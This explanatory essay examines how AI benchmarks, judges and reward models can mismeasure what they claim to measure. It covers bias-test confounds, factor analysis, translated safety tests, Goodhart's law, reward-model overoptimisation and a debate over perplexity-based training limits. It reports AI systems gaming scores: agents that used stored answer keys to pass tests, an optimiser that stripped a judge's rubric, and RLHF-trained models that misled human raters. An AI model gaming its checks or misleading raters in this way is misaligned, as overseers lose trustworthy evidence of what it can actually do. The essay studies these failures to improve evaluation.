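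Desai and colleagues found that BBQ scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They also examined DecodingTrust-Fair, which gives a model facts about a person, including race and gender, and asks whether that person earns more than $50,000. A model scores lower if its predictions differ between groups. These scores correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, but the correlation with knowledge was negative, possibly because a model that knows about real inequality predicts larger gaps.

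*AI 評測標準恐不準確 史丹佛大學指現行方法存隱憂* (林, 2026), a press report on the Stanford research, explains that BBQ can make a biased model look unbiased if the model is good at spotting trick questions, and an unbiased model look biased if it misses the trick. Suppose model A recognizes that information is missing in 95% of questions and picks the stereotype in the rest. Model B recognizes this in 70% and otherwise picks one of the two people at random. A scores 95% and B scores 70%, although only A relies on stereotypes.

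BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers usually report the accuracy score that Desai and colleagues tested, which is often the only bias result in recent commercial model releases. One remedy would be to add matching questions without social groups, such as asking which of two boxes is heavier when the text doesn't say. If a model fails both versions equally often, it has a reasoning problem. Bias is a much more likely explanation if the model fails mainly when the question involves people.

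### One ability or several?

Comparing benchmarks in pairs becomes unwieldy when there are dozens of them. A latent factor model tries to explain all the scores with a few underlying quantities, called factors. For each AI system,

$$x = Lf + e$$

Here x is the list of the system's benchmark scores, f is its position on each factor, and e is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain. L contains the "loadings", which give the effect of each factor on each benchmark. In an exploratory model, the analyst estimates all the loadings from the data. In a confirmatory model, the analyst decides in advance which factors can affect which benchmarks, then tests whether the scores fit that model.

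Item response theory works with individual questions, which psychologists call items. In its three-parameter version, the probability that a system with ability θ answers an item correctly is

$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}$$

The difficulty β is the ability at which a system's chance of answering correctly is halfway between the guessing rate and 1. The guessing rate c is 0.25 for a question with four options. The discrimination α measures how sharply the question separates stronger systems from weaker ones. On a four-option question with a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1, systems with abilities of −0.5 and 0.5 answer correctly 53% and 72% of the time. If α is 3, they do so 39% and 86% of the time, so a question with the higher α gives much better evidence of which system is stronger. When c is 0 and α is 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model with a question in place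 of the rival answer.

Analysts can use the formula to test whether two benchmarks need one ability or two. Desai and colleagues fitted a simpler version, with difficulty as the only item parameter, to pairs of benchmarks and predicted whether held-out answers were correct. They measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer would get a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Giving each model two abilities instead of one raised this figure by only 0.011 for pairs of one reasoning and one knowledge benchmark, but by 0.062 for pairs of refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, where a single ability clearly wasn't enough.

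Item response theory can make tests much shorter. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied it to 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and could predict performance using only 1% to 3% of the questions. This saves a lot of money, but the short version will still measure the wrong property if the full benchmark does.

### A stable factor still needs a name

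A factor comes out of the computer as a column of numbers, and someone has to decide what it represents. The statistics leave a surprising amount of freedom here. Suppose four benchmarks fall into two pairs. Benchmarks in the same pair correlate at 0.64, and benchmarks in different pairs correlate at 0.32. Both of these models fit perfectly:

| Model | Same pair | Different pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two abilities that correlate at 0.5, each with loadings of 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
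| One general ability and a separate one for each pair, all with loadings of about 0.566 | 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64 | 0.32 |

In the first model, systems have two related abilities and no general one, while in the second, a general ability affects every benchmark. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* uses this kind of case to show that correlations alone can't establish whether a general ability exists. Testing more systems would only confirm the correlations of 0.64 and 0.32.

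Even with a fixed number of factors, an analyst can usually rotate them, replacing two factors with two mixtures of them and adjusting the loadings so that the predicted scores stay the same. Analysts normally, and sensibly, choose the rotation that is easiest to interpret, but the others fit the data equally well. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* therefore says that no purely statistical procedure can establish whether a benchmark measures what it is claimed to measure.

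The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *BenchMIRT* in September 2026. It uses multidimensional item response theory, in which a model's answer to one question can depend on several abilities. Ai2 fitted it to the results of 100 models on 16 benchmarks with more than 34,000 questions. Six benchmarks tested general reasoning and ten came from a safety suite, but Ai2 left these labels out of the analysis. The analysis found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning, and both appeared again each time Ai2 repeated it.

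Most benchmarks followed the dimension that their names would suggest, but there were some exceptions:

- BBQ followed general reasoning much more than safety.
- WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also followed reasoning more than safety. Better reasoners got lower scores, because the benchmark rewards models for refusing or not knowing.
- In WildJailbreak, the harmful prompts followed safety more closely, while the harmless ones, which test for over-refusal, followed reasoning.
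- In HarmBench, requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics were much less related to safety than the other harmful requests were.

The repeated runs are good evidence that the dimensions are stable, but they don't show whether the dimensions are named correctly. One would also expect two dimensions from a collection of reasoning tests and safety tests. A collection with many medical or coding benchmarks might produce other dimensions.

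The result for BBQ also doesn't rule out an effect of format. BBQ and WMDP are both multiple-choice tests, as are reasoning benchmarks such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, so the "reasoning" dimension may partly reflect skill at multiple choice. Format is unlikely to explain everything, because scores on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, which call for free text, were still associated with reasoning. An earlier factor analysis of 29 older models by Burnell and colleagues also grouped BBQ with reasoning. The association therefore seems solid, although giving models BBQ's questions without the answer options would show how much of it depends on format.

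The number of dimensions an analyst finds depends on the questions and the models tested. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench on its own and rejected the idea that its questions share one factor. The test compared the correlations between questions with those in random data of the same shape, and several factors were stronger than those in the random data. A statistical model with more dimensions fitted better, but the analysis couldn't show what the extra dimensions represented.

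### What changes when a safety test is translated

Translating a test can also change what it measures. Psychologists say that two versions of a test have measurement invariance if they measure the same thing, and only then are their scores comparable. *Lost in Translation* (2026) applies this idea to bias tests and adds a check. Before attributing a difference to language, evaluators should find out how large a difference the same procedure produces when the language stays the same.

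Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, studied harmful requests in ten languages. This is the other half of the Stanford work in the press report, and Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo are authors of both papers. Evaluators usually report the share of harmful requests that a model answers, but a higher share in Swahili than in English has several possible causes. The model may be less safe in Swahili, Swahili may be harder for models in general, or particular requests may have changed in translation. Zhang and colleagues gave each cause its own term:

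$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i[(\theta_j + \delta_{jL}) - (\beta_i + \gamma_L + \tau_{iL})]\big)$$

θ is the model's overall safety, and δ is the adjustment for how safe that model is in a given language. β is the difficulty of the request in English, γ is the general difficulty of the language, and τ is the extra difficulty of one request in one language. The function σ turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

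The researchers collected 1.9 million responses to 315 requests in ten languages, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each response was safe. Of the 61 model configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, including all 16 of xAI's Grok configurations, although many people expect safety training to work worst in languages with little training data. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Misunderstanding the requests explained little of this, as a check of Grok's answers found misunderstandings in only 2.2%.

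The 22 configurations are less varied than 22 separate models would be, because the full set of 61 comes from 16 base models at different sampling settings. However, Zhang and colleagues found the same reversal in 22 of 53 configurations on a second dataset, this time with fewer Grok configurations and more from OpenAI's GPT family.

Native speakers checked 945 of the translations and found notable problems in about 11%. One translation had turned hot-wiring a car into warming a car, and another had turned drugging a drink into stealing one. A model that helps someone warm a car may then be wrongly scored as unsafe in that language. Mistranslation is a good explanation for some extreme cases but not for most of the differences between languages, because translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ overall. The English originals had problems too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the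 315 supposedly harmful requests as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about how to stop criminals from using a stolen card number.

Separating γ from τ requires an assumption, because every prediction stays the same if an analyst makes Swahili one unit harder in general (γ) and each individual request one unit easier in Swahili (τ). The same problem arises with a judge's bias toward elaboration. Zhang and colleagues therefore choose 40 requests that behave similarly across languages and assume that their τ is close to zero. If translation had made those 40 requests harder too, the estimate of γ would include that effect.

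They also found that a single dimension explained most of the differences in safety. The first factor was more than seven times as strong as the second, above their minimum of three times. On the second dataset the ratio was only 3.3, so they call that result borderline.

### Separating ability from size

Larger language models tend to do better on almost everything, which creates a problem psychologists don't have with people. Suppose scores on a geography quiz and a set of logic puzzles each correlate at 0.7 with model size and are otherwise unrelated. They will correlate with each other at 0.49, and a factor model will produce a "general ability" factor that is just model size.

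Something like this may have happened in earlier work. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns describes a 2024 study in which Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and found that a general factor, which they named Artificial General Ability, accounted for 65.6% of the variance in benchmark results. In Burnell and colleagues' study, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size.

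Computer scientists have approached the same problem with scaling laws, which predict a model's performance from its size or computing power. A version called an observational scaling law first condenses benchmark scores into a few capabilities and then relates these to scale. It condenses the scores with principal component analysis, which treats all the variation in them as meaningful. If one benchmark has a confusing answer format, the effect of that format ends up in the estimated capabilities. A factor model puts at least some of this effect into the error term, e.

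Kearns combines the two in what he calls the structured capabilities model:

| Model | Accounts for model size | Accounts for errors in each benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Latent factor model | No | Yes |
| Observational scaling law | Yes | No |
| Structured capabilities model | Yes | Yes |

In this model, size affects capabilities and capabilities affect scores, with room for error at both steps. Kearns fitted it to the results of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, sarcasm detection and questions about dates. It fitted better than the ordinary factor model on measures that penalise unnecessary complexity, and the dominant factor that seemed to stand for size disappeared. It also predicted scores on tasks left out of the fitting more accurately than the observational scaling law did.

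This is a good reason to distrust a general factor until someone has checked it against size. General ability may still be real, since larger models may really be better at reasoning, and size explained only 25% of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's factor. Kearns also says that the model can't establish causation. Every task in the data was multiple choice, so any skill specific to that format could still look like a capability. Evaluators would also struggle to apply the method to leading commercial models, because developers usually keep the size of these models secret.

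### Can rankings hold when scores don't?

Some researchers think the search for a general measure is a mistake. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji and colleagues compare general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book that claims to contain everything in the world. Any dataset is finite, and it reflects what its creators found important or easy to collect. There is also no agreed list of all possible tasks to sample fairly from, so adding more tasks doesn't make a benchmark general. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for well-defined tasks and stop treating them as evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

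The computer scientist Moritz Hardt accepts much of the criticism of benchmarks. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning" and has studied why they have driven progress despite their faults. His 2026 book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, argues that model rankings can carry over to new data even though the scores often don't.

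The best evidence comes from image recognition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built a new test set for the image benchmark ImageNet, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done better on the old test generally did better on the new one. Salaudeen and Hardt then created ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but deliberately very different in content. When they trained and tested the main model designs of the previous years on it, the designs ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Someone who had used ImageNet to choose a design would have chosen well for ImageNot, even though the design's accuracy on ImageNet would have been a poor estimate of its accuracy on ImageNot.

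Language models are a harder case, because developers train them on different data and some have had more training relevant to a given test. In a 2025 study of 61 models and 24 benchmarks, Guanhua Zhang, Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that the benchmarks often ranked the models differently. When they gave every model the same extra training for each benchmark before testing it, the rankings agreed much better, and a single number per model summarised most of the results.

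Hardt's findings answer part of Raji and colleagues' objection. A benchmark doesn't need to contain everything to identify the better of two designs, provided that its ranking holds for the tasks people care about. But the ImageNot result concerns designs that researchers trained afresh on the new images. It doesn't show that a finished model that does well on one set of tasks will do well on another. The language model result has a similar limit. Preparing models equally is a fair way to compare their potential, but a company that uses a model as released may care more about the original ranking. The single number that summarises the results also needs interpreting, because it could represent general ability, the scale of training, or both.

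### What agreement between rankings proves

*Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) describes benchmark agreement testing, in which researchers assess a benchmark's reliability by comparing its ranking with those of other leaderboards. Strong agreement shows that the ranking isn't specific to one set of questions, but it doesn't show why the rankings agree. Two benchmarks could agree because they measure the same ability, because larger models do better on both, or because their judges favor the same kinds of answers. A judge whose error rates differ between systems can even produce a stable but incorrect ranking.

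Two benchmarks can also correlate highly while disagreeing about the models that matter most. Suppose they rank ten models identically, except that they put the top three in opposite orders. The Spearman correlation is still 0.95. A company choosing between the best two or three models would learn almost nothing from that figure. It should instead check whether the benchmarks agree on those models, using enough questions to tell them apart.

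Small samples also make rankings hard to compare. Desai and colleagues checked their data by comparing their rankings with those from HELM, a large benchmarking project. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks, but 0.25 on the four that they later dropped for their sensitivity to format, probably because HELM shows models some worked examples first and Desai and colleagues didn't. A change of prompt may therefore be enough to reorder models on the same questions. But only three models appeared in both datasets. Without ties, two rankings of three models can only correlate at 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so the averages are weak evidence in either direction.

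Their main results are more informative about where Hardt's defence applies. Rankings on capability benchmarks agreed fairly consistently, so an evaluator can often learn which models are more capable overall without knowing exactly what each benchmark measures. Rankings on benchmarks with the same safety label often disagreed, and a model near the top for refusing harmful requests was often near the bottom for accepting harmless ones. An evaluator who wants to know which model is safest has to decide which of these behaviours matters before any ranking can help.

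## What happens when a score becomes a target

Evaluators usually check a scorer on outputs that nobody chose or shaped to score well. Developers then use its scores to decide which answer to show, which prompt to keep and what to reward in training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) notes that the verdicts of LLM judges now serve as rewards in reinforcement learning (RL), where a model tries answers and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that earn a high reward. A judge that was accurate enough on ordinary answers may be much less accurate on the answers this training produces.

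The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it for control purposes. Goodhart's law is now better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording, in which a measure that becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure". David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant separated several reasons for this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018):

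- Whoever picks the highest score tends to pick an output that the scorer overrated.
- Pushing a score far enough produces outputs unlike any on which people checked the scorer.
- People or systems that gain from a high score may deliberately exploit the scorer's mistakes.

There is also a causal variant, in which someone raises the score by changing something that merely accompanies the property being measured, such as the tidy layout of well-reasoned answers.

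### The best of a thousand answers

Suppose the quality of a system's answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scorer adds an independent normal error with a variance of 0.25, so its scores have a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of about 1.12. This is a good scorer, because its scores correlate with quality at 0.89.

A developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 3.24 × 1.12, or 3.62. Quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in scores, and for normal variables the same share applies to the expected quality of an answer with a given score:

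$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score}] = \frac{1}{1 + 0.25} \times \text{score} = 0.8 \times 3.62 \approx 2.90$$

The other 0.72 is error. The scorer has no bias on average, but it has overrated the answer that won.

Selecting by score was still better than choosing at random, which gives an expected quality of 0, though a perfect scorer would have selected an answer with a quality of about 3.24. When the scoring error is normally distributed, choosing from more answers also keeps improving the quality of the selected answer, although its score rises by more than its quality does.

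Error can do much more damage when it has heavier tails, meaning that very large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose the same scorer also has a flaw that adds 10 points to one answer in a thousand, whatever its quality.

| Answers to choose from | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's quality, normal error | Winner's score, with the flaw | Winner's quality, with the flaw |
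|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.72 | 1.38 | 1.80 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 3.49 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 7.85 | 1.22 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.44 | 11.68 | 1.35 |

Going from 100 answers to 1,000 more than doubles the winner's score but lowers its quality from 2.03 to 1.22, because the winner is now usually an answer that triggered the flaw. Quality recovers slightly at 10,000 because about ten answers trigger the flaw and the best of them wins. If errors had no upper limit and their probability fell slowly enough with size, the winner's expected quality would instead fall towards that of a random answer as the number of answers grew.

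An ordinary validation study would probably miss this flaw, which lowers the correlation between score and quality only from 0.89 to 0.86. A random sample of 500 answers has a 61% chance of including none that trigger it.

Unlike the blind selection in this example, a developer or training process that searches for scoring flaws can find one that affects only one ordinary answer in a billion, and then exploit it in every answer. The frequency of a scoring mistake among ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it can do under optimisation.

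A scorer that was accurate in the range where people tested it can also fail outside that range. For example, a judge may give longer answers higher scores, and people may have checked it only on answers of 100 to 300 words, where the longer ones were better. If training then pushes answers to 2,000 words, the check provides no evidence that the judge's scores are still accurate.

### The reward-model experiments of 2022

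Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A reward model is a scorer trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer. Testing how far a system can optimise against one would normally take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a large reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model.

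1. The gold model compared pairs of answers and produced 100,000 preference labels.
2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
3. They optimised a language model's answers against a proxy, either by keeping the best of n answers or by RL.
4. They scored the optimised answers with the gold model, which the optimisation had not used.

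To compare the two methods, they measured how far the optimised system had moved from the original one. Their measure was the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For the best of n answers, this distance is

$$d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

The proxy's score rose as d increased, while the gold score first rose and then fell. These curves fitted the gold score well, counting the original system as zero:

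$$R_{\text{best of } n} = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

α is the initial rate of improvement, and β determines how quickly the improvement fades and reverses. Their values differ between the two methods and between proxies. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n selection would reach its highest gold score at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more than that would lower the gold score.

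In the earlier example with normal error, the winner's quality is close to 1.2 times d in every row of the table, so α would be about 1.2 and β about zero. A clearly positive β means the proxy's errors get worse as answers move away from the ones it learned from, an effect the example leaves out.

Larger proxies and more labels gave higher gold scores. In the RL experiments, Gao and colleagues also penalised the system for moving away from its starting point. The penalty let the proxy score rise further for a given distance but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance, so it worked much like stopping training early.

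The gold model was itself a reward model, not a person, and may have shared some weaknesses with the proxies, in which case the experiments would have understated the problem. The models are also old now, and the exact curves may not carry over to current judges. But the same independent scorer measured quality at every stage, which many later demonstrations lack.

### A prompt that improved by losing its rubric

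*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on commercial systems, describes loops in which an optimiser LLM repeatedly rewrites another LLM's instructions and keeps the version with the best score. In one loop, the other LLM was a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5, and the optimiser tried to bring its ratings closer to reference ratings.

The optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose without any ratings, and the software that read its answers filled in a 3 for every quality. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the loop selected the broken prompt as the best.

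A judge that gives every program the same score can have a lower average error than one that ranks the programs correctly. If the reference ratings of three programs are 2, 3 and 4, a judge that gives them 3, 4 and 5 ranks them perfectly but has an average error of 1. A judge that gives all three a 3 has an average error of 0.67, though its scores contain no information about which program is best.

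In another case, agents found stored answer keys in their working environment and achieved a pass rate of 100%, although Wahi puts their true capability at 68%. A wrong reference label also led the optimiser to delete correct rules from a compliance prompt, because removing them increased agreement with the label. Six rounds of rewriting a judge's rubric brought only limited improvement. The only reliable gain came from fixing the order in which the judge had to write its output.

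Wahi's test suites had only 9 to 100 cases, and the pass rates come from single runs. For the code ratings, engineers labelled 15 of the 54 repositories, and a model calibrated to their ratings labelled the other 39. A difference of 0.04 on so few repositories could easily be chance. Even if it is, the rubric failure is real, because the loop accepted a prompt that stopped the judge from judging.

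These loops changed prompts, but training changes the model itself and can explore far more ways to raise a score. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Each environment includes the task and whatever decides the reward, so a flaw in either can teach a model unwanted behaviour.

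### Should perplexity set a limit on AI?

Anthropic raised those flawed environments in a dispute about a score that developers would promise not to improve too far. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to capability based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text that it has not trained on and, at each point, gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

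$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i \qquad\qquad \text{perplexity} = e^L$$

L is the log-perplexity, and lower values are better. Researchers also call it pretraining loss because they measure it after pretraining. In this first stage of training, which comes before RL, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

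*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most other AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. If so, perplexity tracks the source of new abilities, including ones nobody has written a test for. A company can also measure perplexity no matter how much of its research has been automated by AI. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. The proposed limits would combine perplexity with other measurements, and developers would not cross them until they had reached agreed milestones in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

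*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis by Cotra and Denain (2026), uses figures that OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) adds that loss has remained a useful measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

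Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main one is that it leaves out everything a model gains from RL. The comparisons that 凤凰网 and Lorica report from the reply use Anthropic's index of overall capability:

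| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Roughly the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) finds the same gap between loss and capability. He points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart.

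Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make the loss look worse. Under a limit, a company that wants to keep training benefits from a bad score, and it is usually easier to worsen a score than to improve one. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that gave the letter Z a probability of zero would have infinite perplexity on any text containing it, but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice this trick, but Larsen and colleagues worry more about changes to training that have a plausible purpose and also worsen the loss.

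The third objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies to do more RL, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. This is a serious concern, because Gao and colleagues' results deteriorated when they optimised more heavily against imperfect rewards.

Perplexities can be impossible to compare even when companies have computed them exactly. David Manheim, who co-wrote the paper on Goodhart's law, gives one reason in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). He notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give a passage a probability whose natural logarithm is −100. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.77, though they predicted the passage equally well. A per-token limit would make the second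 model look much closer to the forbidden range.

Dividing by the number of characters would solve that problem if both companies used the same text, but at present they don't. OpenAI's text comes from its own codebase. Kaplan says readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create a shared dataset fairly easily.

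Pachocki and Kaplan could still disagree even if they shared a dataset and had a result correct to ten decimal places. The result measures how well the model predicts those texts. Pachocki wants to infer from it what the model will be able to do, which requires evidence that abilities change with loss, that later training doesn't alter this relationship much, and that the relationship will hold once companies have a reason to distort the loss. OpenAI's own models are evidence against the second condition. We can't test the third with past losses, because companies recorded them when no limit existed.

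Kaplan's capability index also needs validating, since the comparison assumes that the index measures capability better than loss does. But even a fairly rough index would support the main objection to using loss alone, and Pachocki's post already acknowledges that loss misses advances outside pretraining.

A limit could also slow development even if the score it uses doesn't rank models correctly. Larsen and colleagues support even a simple perplexity limit for this reason, although they think RL on existing pretrained models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also warn that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, and could advance very quickly if it ended. Kaplan would track loss alongside overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. That would make it harder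 to evade a limit by manipulating one number, but each added measure needs its own validation.

### Hidden tests, new labels and other scorers

Keeping test questions secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, a risk that helped to end OpenAI's use of SWE-bench Verified. Wahi hid some cases from the LLMs that diagnosed failures and rewrote prompts. The system warned whenever the pass rate improved only on the visible cases. It also included canary cases that no agent could pass legitimately, so a perfect score would be evidence of cheating.

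Hidden cases give much less protection if the scorer is wrong. The constant rating of 3 would probably have done well on hidden repositories too, because the average rating of those repositories would have been similar. A hidden test also becomes less reliable if developers keep using it to choose between versions. Suppose 100 versions of a system all have a true accuracy of 70%, and their errors are independent. On 500 hidden questions, the best version will score about 75% by luck, and its expected score on new questions is still 70%. Reusing a test need not ruin the ranking of systems that really differ. The ranking on ImageNet, for example, stayed largely the same on a new test set.

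Repeated relabelling deals more directly with outputs outside the range of the original check. People label what the system produces now, and the developer uses the new labels to update the scorer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) compared this with collecting all the labels at the start, using agents that learned games from comparisons between short clips of play. Agents trained with only early labels did poorly. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies.

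New labels help only if the labellers notice the problem. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models against learned predictors of human approval, then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. People approved of more answers from the trained models, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18 points on programming problems. The researchers could detect this because they had correct answers and program tests to check the judgements against. If the same people had relabelled the answers under the same time limit, they would have rewarded the misleading ones again.

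Changing scorers works best when the new scorer makes different mistakes. In the earlier example with normal error, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers scored 3.62 but had an expected quality of 2.90. A second scorer with independent error would give that answer about 2.90 on average, revealing the overestimate. The study in which nine judges were worth about two votes implies that errors correlate at 0.44. At that correlation, the second scorer would give the answer about 3.22 on average, and almost half of the overestimate would remain.

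The developer could also average the scores from the two independent scorers before choosing, which would raise the winner's expected quality from 2.90 to about 3.06. Averaging would not protect against the rare flaw that adds 10 points, because it only halves the bonus to 5, which is still enough to win in most cases. Requiring a good score from both scorers would protect against the flaw, provided the second scorer did not share it.

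Some practical evidence suggests that changing a scorer reveals what the old one missed. Cognition's SWE-2 model dropped in the ranking when the company updated FrontierCode. The new version also had harder standards, so the drop doesn't prove that the model had exploited the old version.

Wahi combined different kinds of scorers. Fixed mechanical checks could reject a proposed prompt even when an LLM reviewer, called the Teacher, approved it, and the system then measured the new prompt's pass rate before keeping it. The Teacher was still a weak point, because the optimiser received its objections to a rejected draft and could try again up to three times. A draft that finally passed might have improved only in ways the Teacher could detect.
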